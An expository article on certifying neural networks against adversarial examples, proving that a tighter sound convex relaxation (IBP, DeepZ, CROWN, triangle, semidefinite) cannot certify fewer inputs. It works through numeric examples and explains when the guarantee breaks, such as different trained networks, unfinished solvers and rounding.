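# Why a tighter sound relaxation cannot lower certified robustness, and where the guarantee stops

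## What a robustness certificate claims and how a relaxation produces one

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a neural network misclassifies it. In images, the change can be too small for a person to notice. Researchers usually measure a network's resistance by running attacks, which search for such inputs, but when one attack fails, a better one might still succeed. Robustness certification instead tries to prove that, for a given input, no perturbation within a stated set changes the network's prediction.

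Exact proofs are slow on all but small networks, so most certifiers solve a relaxation, an easier problem whose feasible set contains everything the real network can do on the allowed inputs. Relaxations differ in tightness, meaning how close the resulting bound comes to the true worst case. For a fixed network and a sound method, a relaxation that lies inside another certifies at least as many inputs, and none that an attacker can break. Some published results look like counterexamples, and explaining them mostly requires finding out what else changed.

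### The margin problem

Take a classifier $f$ that maps an input $x$ to one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. Let $x_0$ be a test input with correct class $y$. The usual perturbation set is the $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius $\varepsilon$,

$$B = \{x : |x_i - x_{0,i}| \le \varepsilon \ \text{for every coordinate } i\},$$

which lets an attacker move every coordinate (every pixel value, for an image) by up to $\varepsilon$, independently of the others. The margin at $x$ is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class:

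$$m(x) = f_y(x) - \max_{k \ne y} f_k(x).$$

The prediction holds at $x$ as long as $m(x) > 0$, so the network is robust at $x_0$ exactly when $m^* = \min_{x \in B} m(x)$ is positive. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Li, Xie and Li (2020), splits this into an equivalent set of minimisations, one for each rival class. *Towards Optimal Branching of Linear and Semidefinite Relaxations*, by Anderson, Ma and colleagues (2021), poses a more general problem that allows any polytope of inputs and any polyhedron of "safe" outputs. Classification under an $\ell_\infty$ ball is a special case.

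A certificate covers only one input and one perturbation set, so it guarantees nothing about a rotated image, a slightly larger $\varepsilon$ or the next image in the test set.

Most of the theory concerns ReLU networks. Each hidden neuron computes a weighted sum $\hat z$ of the previous layer's outputs plus a constant, then outputs $z = \max(0, \hat z)$. A neuron is active when $\hat z$ is positive, so that $z = \hat z$, and inactive otherwise, when $z = 0$. The rest of the network is linear, so only these maxima make certification difficult.

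### Why the exact minimum is hard

Suppose that for each hidden neuron we have intermediate bounds $l \le \hat z \le u$ that hold over the whole ball. If $l \ge 0$, the neuron is active throughout and $z = \hat z$. If $u \le 0$, it is inactive throughout and $z = 0$. If $l < 0 < u$, the neuron is unstable, meaning it may be active or inactive depending on the input. Once we fix a case for every unstable neuron, the network is linear and a linear program gives the exact minimum for that combination of cases, but $k$ unstable neurons have up to $2^k$ combinations.

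*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) tested its exact solver on prototype networks for aircraft collision avoidance with 300 ReLUs each. Splitting on all 300 would produce about $2 \times 10^{90}$ linear programs. Reluplex avoids most of the splits, but it can still take several hours on a single example for a network of that size, according to *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018).

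A cleverer search might do better on many networks, but probably not on all of them. Katz and colleagues showed how to turn a 3-SAT formula, a standard hard problem in logic, into a ReLU network. The formula is a list of clauses, each of which holds if at least one of its three literals $q_1, q_2, q_3$ is true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the network computes for each clause

$$1 - \max(0,\ 1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3),$$

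which equals 1 if any literal is true and 0 if none is. Adding up the clauses gives an output that reaches the number of clauses only if some assignment satisfies them all. A fast method for deciding which outputs a network can reach would thus be a fast method for 3-SAT.

*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired gaps in the original NP-completeness proof by Katz and colleagues. The hardness half of that proof needs each input to be close to 0 or 1, because network inputs are real numbers and three literals of one third each would add up to 1 and make a clause count as true. Katz and colleagues tried to enforce this by adding ReLUs that require $\max(0, \epsilon - x) + \max(0, x - 1 + \epsilon)$ to lie between 0 and a small $\epsilon$, but $x = 0.5$ also meets the requirement, since both terms are zero there. The other half, which shows that the problem is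 in NP, needs a short witness that a computer can check quickly. The original proof used an input as the witness without bounding how many digits it might need. Sälzer and Lange instead guess whether each ReLU is active or inactive and use a linear program to find the input. The problem is therefore solvable in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays bounded.

Strictly, searching for a counterexample is the problem in NP. Proving robustness is the complementary problem, which Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, places in co-NP for the $\ell_\infty$ ball. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that checking whether a single output stays below a threshold is coNP-hard even with one hidden layer. Li and colleagues cite a result that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a certified radius within a constant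 factor of the true one.

These are worst-case results, and a particular trained network may be far easier. They do explain why the field turned to bounds.

### What a relaxation puts in place of a ReLU

A relaxation keeps the linear parts of the network and replaces each equation $z = \max(0, \hat z)$ with inequalities that hold for every solution with $\hat z$ in $[l, u]$. The values the network computes on any allowed input still satisfy the new constraints, but so do many combinations of values that no input produces. The certifier minimises the margin over this larger set, or computes a lower bound on that minimum, and issues a certificate if the result is positive. Enlarging a feasible set cannot raise the minimum, so the result never exceeds $m^*$. If the result is zero or negative, the certifier cannot tell whether the input is non-robust or the relaxation is too loose.

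For an unstable neuron, the line from $(l, 0)$ to $(u, u)$ has slope $\lambda = u/(u - l)$. Four replacements are common.

Interval bound propagation (IBP) keeps only the bounds $0 \le z \le u$. It discards how $z$ depends on $\hat z$, along with every dependency between neurons.

The two parallel lines of DeepZ, which Roth (2021), in *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification*, identifies with an earlier method called Fast-Lin, are

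$$\lambda \hat z \ \le\ z\ \le\ \lambda(\hat z - l).$$

CROWN, the method that Zhang and colleagues introduced and that others published as DeepPoly, keeps the upper line and frees the slope of the lower one:

$$\alpha \hat z \ \le\ z\ \le\ \lambda(\hat z - l), \qquad \alpha = 1 \text{ if } u \ge |l|, \text{ otherwise } \alpha = 0.$$

This rule is a heuristic that minimizes the area between the lower line and the ReLU. Any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 gives a valid lower line. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) describes a later variant, α-CROWN, that searches for good slopes by gradient descent.

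The triangle relaxation uses both extreme lower lines at once:

$$z \ge 0, \qquad z \ge \hat z, \qquad z \le \lambda(\hat z - l).$$

It is the smallest convex set that contains the graph of the ReLU on $[l, u]$, so it lies inside the other three.

A toy network shows the differences in numbers. Let the input be a single number with $x_0 = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 2$, so that $x$ ranges over $[-1, 3]$. Two hidden neurons receive $x$ and $x + 2$. The first is unstable, with $l = -1$, $u = 3$ and $\lambda = 0.75$; the second is always active, so $z_2 = x + 2$. Let the margin be

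$$m = z_1 - 0.9\,z_2 + 2.1.$$

The margin's true minimum is 0.3, at $x = 0$, so the network is robust here. IBP combines the smallest $z_1$, which is 0, with the largest $z_2$, which is 5, although no single input produces both, and gets a lower bound of $-2.4$. The parallel-line relaxation uses $z_1 \ge 0.75x$, so the margin is at least $0.3 - 0.15x$, which is $-0.15$ at worst. CROWN sets $\alpha = 1$ because 3 exceeds 1, and its lower bound is $0.3 + 0.1x$, which is 0.2 at worst. The triangle relaxation gives the exact minimum, 0.3.

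| Relaxation | Lower limit on $z$ | Upper limit on $z$ | Area of the region | Area for $l=-1$, $u=3$ | Margin bound in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval (IBP) | $0$ | $u$ | $u(u-l)$ | 12 | −2.4 |
| Parallel lines (DeepZ) | $\lambda \hat z$ | $\lambda(\hat z - l)$ | $-lu$ | 3 | −0.15 |
| CROWN | $\alpha \hat z$ | $\lambda(\hat z - l)$ | $\tfrac12 (u-l)\min(u,-l)$ | 2 | 0.2 |
| Triangle | $\max(0, \hat z)$ | $\lambda(\hat z - l)$ | $-\tfrac12 lu$ | 1.5 | 0.3 |

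So two of the four methods certify this input and two do not, though the network is the same. With other weights the parallel lines can beat CROWN, so the last column is not a general ranking. The triangle matches the true minimum here because only one neuron is unstable. With several unstable neurons, its bound is usually below the true minimum too.

### From one neuron to a whole network

In a deep network the linear methods work backwards from the margin. They write the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs, then replace each output by its lower line where the weight is positive and by its upper line where it is negative. The result is a weighted sum over the layer before, and the substitution repeats until only the input remains. What is left is a linear function $a \cdot x + c$ that lies below the margin everywhere on the ball, and its minimum has a closed form:

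$$a \cdot x_0 - \varepsilon \sum_i |a_i| + c.$$

A relaxation with one lower line gives bounds without a solver. Zhang and colleagues report certified bounds for networks with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. The triangle relaxation has two lower lines, so it needs a linear program.

All the formulas except those for stable neurons contain the intermediate bounds $l$ and $u$. Roth points out that computing these exactly is as hard as the original problem, so certifiers approximate them too. The faster method is interval arithmetic. To get the lower limit of a neuron's input, it takes the previous layer's lower limits where the weights are positive and the upper limits where they are negative. The more careful method treats each hidden neuron as if it were the output and runs the backward substitution from there. The work then grows with the square of the number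 of layers instead of linearly, but the bounds are tighter. LeCates and Wu note that with tighter intermediate bounds, fewer neurons count as unstable, and the relaxations of those that remain are smaller.

"The triangle relaxation" does not fully describe a certifier, because two tools can use the same inequalities with different intermediate bounds and return different margins. The bounds also change with $\varepsilon$, so Zhang and colleagues use binary search to find the largest radius they can certify, recomputing everything at each step.

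### Sound, complete and three kinds of robust accuracy

A certifier is sound if it never certifies an input that is not robust. It is complete if, given enough time, it certifies every robust input. An exact search through all the ReLU cases is both sound and complete. A relaxation on its own is normally sound but incomplete. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) classifies such methods as "approximate verification", though the certificates a sound method issues hold exactly.

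A sound method never issues a false certificate, which is a claim that an input is robust when it has an adversarial example within the allowed perturbations. The terms "false positive" and "false negative" can be confusing here because their meaning depends on what is being tested for. Li and colleagues count certifying a robust input as a true positive, which makes a false certificate a false positive, and Roth likewise calls a robust input that goes uncertified a false negative. The two terms swap if the certifier is treated as a detector of vulnerable inputs. Randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote, gives certificates that hold only with a stated probability, such as 99.9%, so the argument for sound relaxations does not apply to it without modification.

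Over a test set these notions turn into percentages. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and a given certifier proves robust. Exact robust accuracy is the share that the network classifies correctly and that are truly robust, whether or not anyone can prove it. Attack accuracy is the share on which a given attack finds no adversarial example, with a misclassified input counting as already broken. For a sound certifier,

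$$\text{certified accuracy} \ \le\ \text{exact robust accuracy} \ \le\ \text{attack accuracy}.$$

If a certifier proves 600 of 1,000 test images robust and the best attack fails on 800, the true share of robust images is between 60% and 80%. A better certifier raises the lower bound and a better attack reduces the upper bound, but neither changes the true share.

The word "accuracy" can also cause confusion. When Anderson and colleagues write that certain relaxations that require a lot of computation "gain accuracy", they mean that the bound is tighter, or closer to $m^*$. Elsewhere in machine learning, accuracy means standard accuracy, the share of unperturbed test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Swapping one relaxation for another after training changes none of the network's weights or predictions, so it can change certified accuracy but not standard accuracy or exact robust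 accuracy. If the relaxation is part of the training loss, however, changing it produces a different network.

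## The proof that tighter sound relaxations certify more and never too much

If the network, test inputs and perturbation set stay fixed, switching to a tighter sound relaxation cannot lower certified robustness. The proof takes a few lines and relies on the fact that enlarging a feasible set cannot raise the minimum. Most of the difficulty is in checking that two real certifiers meet the conditions.

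### No false certificates

Each point in the true set $S$ is a list containing one input from the ball $B$ and every value the network computes from it. For a single rival class, the margin is a linear function $g$ of this list, and the minimum of $g$ over $S$ is $m^*$. With several rivals, a certifier repeats the calculation for each and keeps the lowest result. A relaxation replaces $S$ with another set $R$, and $m_R$ is the minimum of $g$ over $R$.

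Suppose $S \subseteq R$. Some input in the ball attains the true minimum, and its list of values belongs to $S$, so it also belongs to $R$. The minimum over $R$ cannot exceed the value of $g$ at one of $R$'s own points, hence

$$m_R \le m^*.$$

If $m_R > 0$, then $m^* > 0$ and the input is robust. If the input instead has an adversarial example, the list for that example has $g \le 0$ and lies in $R$, so $m_R \le 0$ and the certifier cannot issue a certificate.

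In *Cascading Robustness Verification*, Maleki and Adibi (2026) express this by stating that the set of false positives is empty. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the condition as a rule for designers, who may add fake activations to the relaxed set but must never leave out a true one. The proof doesn't use convexity, which only makes the minimum easier to compute. It also doesn't require $R$ to be close to $S$, so a very loose relaxation is still sound, although it certifies almost nothing.

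The constraints that define $R$ contain intermediate bounds, which the certifier usually gets from a relaxation too. We can prove these bounds valid with the same argument, one layer at a time. The ball gives valid bounds on the inputs of the first hidden layer. If the bounds are valid up to some layer, the relaxed set for those layers contains every true list of values, so minimising and maximising the next neuron's input over that set gives valid bounds on that input. However, a single invalid bound in an early layer can cut real activations out of $R$, and then nothing computed from $R$ is guaranteed.

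### A smaller relaxed set never certifies less

Now take two relaxations with $S \subseteq R_1 \subseteq R_2$. Applying the same fact twice gives

$$m_{R_2} \le m_{R_1} \le m^*.$$

Any input that $R_2$ certifies has $m_{R_2} > 0$, so $m_{R_1} > 0$ and $R_1$ certifies it too. This holds for each input separately, so switching from $R_2$ to $R_1$ never loses a certified input.

The simplest way to get nested sets is to add constraints. In *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026), Maleki, Sadig and colleagues start from the triangle relaxation and add variables that represent products of pairs of neuron values, with constraints that tie each product to its factors. They prove that including more pairs cannot loosen the bound as long as the limits on the variables stay the same. Their relaxed set has more variables than the triangle's, so containment here means that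 deleting the extra variables from any allowed point leaves a point that satisfies the triangle's constraints.

Maleki and colleagues extend the ordering to semidefinite programming (SDP), which links all the products through one large matrix constraint. The SDP bound is at least as tight as those of the other relaxations in the ordering if it keeps their linear constraints. That condition needs checking because the basic SDP that Anderson and colleagues describe, unlike the triangle relaxation, has no intermediate bounds.

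In *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021), Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues prove containment for a simpler pair of relaxations, IBP and the tighter hBox. hBox treats unstable neurons exactly as IBP does, but for an active neuron it keeps the equation $z = \hat z$ where IBP keeps only an interval. Every point that hBox allows therefore also satisfies the IBP constraints. They tested both methods on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, using 24 combinations of trained network and perturbation radius, and IBP never certified more images than hBox. The two tied on several networks, while on one, IBP certified 0.1% of the test images and hBox certified 87.8%.

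### Four inputs worked through

Let each input have two features, $x$ and $b$. An attacker can set $x$ to anything in $[-1, 1]$ but cannot change $b$. Let the margin be

$$g = b - \max(0, x) + 2\max(0, x - \tfrac12).$$

The margin falls from $b$ at $x = 0$ to $b - 0.5$ at $x = ½$, then rises back to $b$ at $x = 1$, so its true minimum is $b - 0.5$.

IBP combines the first neuron's highest value, 1, with the second's lowest, 0, which gives $b - 1$.

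The triangle relaxation limits the first neuron to at most $(x + 1)/2$ and the second to at least $\max(0, x - \tfrac12)$. It minimises

$$b - \tfrac12(x + 1) + 2\max(0, x - \tfrac12),$$

which is lowest at $x = \tfrac12$, where it equals $b - 0.75$.

Suppose the test set has four inputs, all classified correctly, and a crude attack tries only $x = -1$, 0 and 1. The margin equals $b$ at all three points, so the attack never finds a failure.

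| $b$ | IBP bound | Triangle bound | True minimum | Lowest margin the attack finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.6 | −0.35 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | −0.4 | −0.15 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.15 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Inputs with a positive value | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

IBP certifies one input, the triangle relaxation certifies that input and one more, and three inputs are truly robust. The attack counts four inputs as robust because it does not test $x = \tfrac12$, where the input with $b = 0.4$ has a margin of −0.1. No relaxation that contains the true set can certify that input, however tight it is.

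The input with $b = 0.6$ is robust, but neither relaxation certifies it. Splitting the range of $x$ at 0 lets the triangle relaxation certify it. On the left half, both neurons are inactive and the margin is $b$. On the right half, the first neuron is active, so its output is exactly $x$, and the bound rises to $b - 0.5$, the true minimum. The same split does not improve the IBP bound, because on the right half IBP still combines an output of 1 from one neuron with an output of 0 from the other.

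Anderson and colleagues prove the general version for the triangle relaxation, that the worst result over all the parts of a split range is a valid bound for the whole range. For one hidden layer, they also show that this bound is never looser than the one without splitting, provided the intermediate bounds on each part lie within the original ones. They add that a poorly chosen split may not improve the bound.

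### From single inputs to a test set

Give each test input a 1 if a method counts it as robust and a 0 if not. For every input, the score under $R_2$ is at most the score under $R_1$, which is at most the true score. An attack that reports only genuine adversarial examples can never break a robust input, so its score is at least the true one. Averaging preserves all these inequalities, so the earlier chain extends to two relaxations:

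$$\text{certified accuracy with } R_2 \le \text{certified accuracy with } R_1 \le \text{exact robust accuracy} \le \text{attack accuracy}.$$

In the example, the four values are 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. Misclassified inputs need no special treatment because the unperturbed input is in the ball. If the network gets it wrong, the true minimum is zero or negative.

Some papers report robust error, which is 100% minus robust accuracy, so the order is reversed. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) reports errors for a small MNIST network at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. PGD, a gradient-based attack, showed that the error was at least 13.39%, and an exact solver found 14.45%. The triangle relaxation, with intermediate bounds from the same relaxation, left 17.24% of the images misclassified or uncertified, and a faster linear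 method left 18.32%. The corresponding accuracies are 86.61%, 85.55%, 82.76% and 81.68%.

The order was the same in all eleven listed settings. In seven of them, though, the exact solver hit its one-hour limit on some images, so it produced only lower and upper bounds on the true error. For one network, these bounds were 16.25% and 34.37%.

Certified radius follows the same order as certified accuracy. For one input, let the exact radius be the largest $\varepsilon$ below which no adversarial example exists. If $R_1$ lies inside $R_2$ at every $\varepsilon$, then $R_1$ certifies every radius that $R_2$ certifies, so

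$$\text{radius with } R_2 \le \text{radius with } R_1 \le \text{exact radius} \le \text{distance to any adversarial example an attack finds}.$$

In the example, the ball is centred at $x = 0$ and $\varepsilon$ varies. The IBP bound is $b - \varepsilon$. The triangle bound is the same up to $\varepsilon = 0.5$, and beyond that it is $b - 0.25 - \varepsilon/2$. The true margin never falls below $b - 0.5$, so when $b$ is above 0.5, no perturbation of $x$ changes the prediction.

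| $b$ | Radius with IBP | Radius with the triangle | Exact radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | unlimited |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.3 | unlimited |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.9 | unlimited |

Certifiers find these radii by binary search, which assumes that a method that fails at one radius also fails at every larger one. If a heuristic bound violates this assumption, the search can stop too early. The radius it reports is still valid, but comparing two such radii may be misleading.

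### Tighter on average is not enough

Containment is a stronger condition than being tighter on average. Suppose a third sound method gave bounds of −0.2, −0.1, −0.05 and −0.1 on the four inputs. Its average distance from the true minimum would be about 0.39, against 0.5 for IBP, yet it would certify none of them while IBP certifies one. Most of its improvement is on inputs where the bound is still too loose to certify, and it is looser than IBP on the one input that IBP certifies.

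Jovanović and colleagues observed a far larger reversal on real networks. They first measured tightness on eight networks trained without any certifier, as the area under the curve of the share of certified inputs against $\varepsilon$. CROWN had the largest area on all eight, followed by DeepZ and then IBP. When they then certified a network trained with IBP at $\varepsilon = 0.3$, IBP certified 86.8% of the test images, DeepZ 46.7% and CROWN 12.4%.

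This doesn't contradict the proof, because neither set contains the other. When a neuron's input is negative, DeepZ's lower line allows a negative output, which IBP rules out. When the input is at its lower limit $l$, IBP allows an output as high as $u$, which DeepZ rules out. The same problem occurs in networks with S-shaped activations. *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks* (2022) reports frequent cases in which an approximation that its designers had claimed was tighter gave a smaller certified bound.

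### Running several certifiers

When two methods are not nested, we can run both and keep the better result. Suppose $L_1, \dots, L_n$ are sound lower bounds for the same input, meaning that each is at most $m^*$. The largest of them is one of these numbers, so it is also at most $m^*$:

$$\max(L_1, \dots, L_n) \le m^*.$$

The combination is therefore sound, and it certifies every input that at least one of the methods certifies. On the four-input network, the parallel lines of DeepZ give a higher bound than CROWN, $b - 0.75$ compared with $b - 1$. CROWN had the higher bound on the network with margin $z_1 - 0.9z_2 + 2.1$. Running both methods would get the better bound on each network.

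Maleki and Adibi use this result to save time by running a fast certifier first and passing on only the inputs it fails to certify. Maleki and colleagues apply the same idea to each rival class separately, which can certify more. Suppose one method returns bounds of 0.2 and −0.1 against two rivals, and another returns −0.1 and 0.2. Neither method certifies the input alone, but taking the better bound for each rival gives 0.2 for both, which certifies it. In their tests on a fully connected MNIST network, this procedure matched the certified accuracy of the SDP method and cut the average time by up to 86.3%.

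Imposing both sets of constraints in a single problem gives a bound at least as high as the larger of the two separate bounds, and it can be strictly higher. In the four-input example, with the upper line kept for the first neuron, the bound is $b - 1$ if the second neuron has only the constraint $z_2 \ge 0$, and $b - 3$ if it has only $z_2 \ge x - \tfrac12$. The triangle relaxation uses both constraints at once and gets $b - 0.75$.

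Combining certifiers is risky because all of them have to be sound. If one wrongly certifies an input because of a bug, the combination certifies it too. A second certifier can add inputs to the certified list, including wrong ones, but can never remove any.

### When the solver stops early

The proof so far assumes that the certifier finds $m_R$ exactly, but soundness only requires a lower bound on $m_R$. Weak duality is a standard way to get one. Each minimisation problem has a dual problem, and every allowed solution of the dual, even one far from the best, gives a lower bound on the original minimum.

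The four-input example shows how this works. Give the second neuron the lower line $z_2 \ge \alpha(x - \tfrac12)$, which is valid for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Minimising over $x$ then leads to the bound

$$L(\alpha) = b - \tfrac12 - \alpha - |2\alpha - \tfrac12|.$$

The bound is $b - 1$ at $\alpha = 0$ and $b - 3$ at $\alpha = 1$, and it reaches its maximum of $b - 0.75$, the triangle value, at $\alpha = \tfrac14$. Every $\alpha$ in $[0, 1]$ gives a valid bound, so an optimiser can stop early. Salman and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the best dual bound for a relaxation of this kind equals the relaxed minimum, so a certifier that solves the dual to optimality gets the same bound as one that minimises over the relaxation directly.

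Stopping early is dangerous when the solver works on the original problem, because the value of $g$ at its current best point is at or above the relaxed minimum. For $b = 0.4$, a solver might begin at $x = -1$ with both neurons at zero, where $g = 0.4$. If the program reported 0.4 as its bound, it would certify the one input that is not robust.

Even when the early bound is valid, the comparison between two relaxations can fail. Containment guarantees that the minimum for $R_1$ is at least as high as the minimum for $R_2$, but this guarantee doesn't cover an unfinished calculation for $R_1$. In the first cascade that Maleki and Adibi report, the SDP method alone certified 22% of the inputs, and putting a looser linear method in front of it raised the total to 36%. In principle, the tighter method alone should have matched the combination. They attribute the difference to the SDP solver, which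 often failed to converge. They also mention that the network was trained with a different SDP formulation from the one used in the test, so convergence may not be the only cause.

### What a real trade-off would require

A tighter relaxation can lower certified robustness only if at least one premise of the proof fails. Some premises are needed for the individual certificates to be valid, while others are needed only to compare two relaxations.

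| Premise | What depends on it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Both relaxations certify the same network | The comparison | Each relaxation was used to train its own network |
| The test inputs and the perturbation set are the same | The comparison | The papers use different images or a different $\varepsilon$ |
| The relaxed set contains the true set | Every certificate | An intermediate bound is wrong, or the code has a bug |
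| The tighter set lies inside the looser one | The comparison | A heuristic picks bounds that are not nested |
| The reported number is no higher than the relaxed minimum | Every certificate | The program reports an unfinished minimisation |
| The solver finishes the tighter problem | The comparison | It reaches a time limit or fails to converge |
| Arithmetic is exact | Both | The computer rounds |

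The last premise is false in practice for most certifiers. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of networks designed to be certifiable, notes that the guarantees are proved for real numbers but the programs use floating-point arithmetic.

Containment can fail even when the formulas for a single neuron are nested. Jovanović and colleagues discuss β-CROWN, a linear method that can certify more than the triangle relaxation in practice, although the triangle is provably tighter. In those comparisons, β-CROWN improved its intermediate bounds during the run, while the triangle relaxation used fixed ones. If both methods use the same fixed intermediate bounds, β-CROWN cannot produce a better final bound than the triangle relaxation.

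When the networks can differ, Jovanović and colleagues compare the highest certified accuracy that any choice of weights could reach under each relaxation, and show that this maximum is at least as high for the tighter one. With the weights that are best for the looser relaxation, the tighter relaxation certifies at least as many inputs, and its own best weights do at least as well. Good weights therefore exist, but gradient-based training may not find them.

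The proof also helps with debugging when someone finds an adversarial example for an input that a program has certified. The first step is to check that the example lies within the perturbation set and that the network really misclassifies it. The next is to run it through the network, record every neuron's value and substitute these values into the relaxation's constraints. If they violate a constraint, that constraint excludes a true activation and the relaxation is unsound. A tiny violation is probably caused by rounding. If the values satisfy every constraint, the relaxed minimum is zero or negative, so the solver must have reported a number that was too high.

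## How existing relaxations rank and how far they fall short of the exact value

If one relaxation lies inside another, the inner one certifies at least as much. Most pairs in common use are not nested, so researchers rank them by running them on trained networks, and the ranking can change with the network. Even the best relaxation usually gives a bound below the true minimum margin $m^*$, and on many networks the gap is large.

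### Orderings with a proof

Jovanović and colleagues note that only a few pairs of relaxations, such as hBox and IBP, have a proven strict ordering. The most useful ordering result comes from Salman and colleagues, who prove that the triangle relaxation is the smallest convex set containing the ReLU's graph, so any other convex relaxation of that neuron must contain the triangle.

This holds only if both relaxations use the same intermediate bounds. Suppose a neuron's input lies in $[-1, 1]$. A triangle built on the looser bounds $-1$ and $3$ allows an output of 0.75 at $\hat z = 0$, while DeepZ's parallel lines, built on $-1$ and $1$, allow at most 0.5.

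The slope $\alpha$ of the lower line gives another ordering. DeepZ sets $\alpha = \lambda$ and CROWN sets it to 0 or 1, so both are special cases of α-CROWN, which may choose any slope between 0 and 1. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) prove in *Beta-CROWN* that, with fixed intermediate bounds, the best choice of slopes gives exactly the minimum of the triangle relaxation. A fully optimised α-CROWN is therefore at least as tight as DeepZ and CROWN, and it needs no linear-programming solver.

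| Pair | What is known |
|---|---|
| hBox and IBP | hBox is tighter (proved) |
| Triangle and any other convex single-neuron relaxation | The triangle is at least as tight if the intermediate bounds are equal (proved) |
| α-CROWN with the best slopes, and DeepZ or CROWN | α-CROWN is at least as tight if the intermediate bounds are equal (proved) |
| CROWN and DeepZ | Not nested; CROWN is usually tighter in measurements |
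| DeepZ or CROWN, and IBP | Not nested; IBP is looser in measurements on normally trained networks |
| Basic semidefinite relaxation and triangle | Not nested; either can be tighter |

Salman and colleagues mention that the triangle relaxation can be tighter than the semidefinite relaxation when a layer has only one neuron, while the semidefinite relaxation is tighter for other networks.

### A measured ranking

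Jovanović and colleagues compared the remaining pairs by the area under the curve of certified share against $\varepsilon$. For a convolutional network with standard training on MNIST, the area was 0.73 for IBP, 1.76 for hBox, 2.15 for CROWN-IBP, 3.00 for DeepZ and 3.36 for CROWN.

If a method that certifies an image at one radius also certifies it at every smaller radius, then the height of the curve at $\varepsilon$ is the share of images whose certified radius is at least $\varepsilon$. The area under the curve is then the average certified radius, up to a choice of units. On this network, CROWN's average radius was about 4.6 times IBP's.

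CROWN-IBP computes its intermediate bounds with IBP and uses CROWN only for the final margin. Its area is about a third smaller than CROWN's, even though both draw lines by the same rule. So on this network, loose intermediate bounds reduce the area by more than the choice between DeepZ's lines and CROWN's changes it.

The area is an average for one network, and Jovanović and colleagues use it to compare methods only within a fixed setting. This restriction matters because IBP certified far more images than CROWN on the network they trained with IBP. Of the four steps in the ranking, only the one from IBP to hBox has been proved.

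### The single-neuron barrier

In 2019, Salman and colleagues asked how much certifiers could gain from better relaxations of individual neurons. Their framework keeps the linear layers exact and replaces each activation function with a convex lower bound and a concave upper bound. It includes DeepZ, CROWN and the triangle relaxation. The triangle is the tightest choice for a ReLU, so no method in the framework can give tighter bounds than a triangle relaxation whose intermediate bounds are also computed with the triangle.

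Some certifiers seemed to avoid this limit by working with the dual of the exact problem, without relaxing any ReLU first. A dual method removes the equations of the network and charges a price for violating them. For fixed prices $\mu$ and $\nu$, an unstable neuron then contributes

$$\min_{l \le \hat z \le u} \big(\mu \hat z - \nu \max(0, \hat z)\big).$$

The expression is linear on each side of zero, so its minimum is at $\hat z = l$, $0$ or $u$. The corresponding points on the ReLU's graph are $(l, 0)$, $(0, 0)$ and $(u, u)$, the three corners of the triangle. A linear function on a triangle also reaches its minimum at a corner, so replacing the ReLU with the triangle changes nothing. This is true for all prices, including the best ones. Since the relaxed problem and its own dual also have the same optimum,

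$$\text{best dual bound for the exact problem} = \text{triangle minimum} \le m^*.$$

Salman and colleagues prove the equality for many activation functions, including sigmoid and tanh, using the appropriate convex hull instead of the triangle. They call the common value a convex relaxation barrier.

Salman and colleagues then measured how far the barrier is from the exact value. Computing the barrier requires two linear programs for every hidden neuron, one for its lower bound and one for its upper bound, plus one for each rival class. The experiments ran on a cluster of 1,000 CPU nodes and took more than 22 CPU-years. For ten images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, they searched for the largest radius each relaxation could certify and the smallest radius at which the PGD attack succeeded.

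On MNIST networks trained normally or on adversarial examples, the attack's radius was 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius. The ratio was below 1.5 on MNIST networks trained with a relaxation, and between 1.5 and 2 on CIFAR-10. Solving the linear programs exactly gave only slightly better results than a fast method that set the dual variables by a rule.

These ratios overstate how loose the relaxation is if the attack missed closer adversarial examples. The exact solver's results are better evidence. On the adversarially trained MNIST network, the solver showed that the error was at most 34.37%, while the triangle relaxation left 61.59% of test images misclassified or uncertified. At least 27% of the test images were therefore robust, but no method in the framework could certify them.

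Salman and colleagues list three sources of the looseness. The relaxation treats the inputs of neurons in the same layer as if they could vary independently within their intermediate bounds. Errors in early intermediate bounds make later bounds looser. Each unstable neuron also adds error. The barrier applies only to methods that relax one activation at a time, and later work has tried to reduce each of these sources.

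### Constraints on several inputs or neurons

The maximum of two numbers shows what the triangle relaxation misses. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ each range over $[0, 1]$, and let the margin be

$$m = 1.2 - x_2 - \max(0, x_1 - x_2) = 1.2 - \max(x_1, x_2).$$

The true minimum margin is 0.2. The neuron's input $x_1 - x_2$ lies in $[-1, 1]$, so the triangle relaxation allows outputs up to $\tfrac12(x_1 - x_2 + 1)$. At $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ this upper limit is 0.5, although the real output is 0, so the lower bound on the margin falls to $-0.3$.

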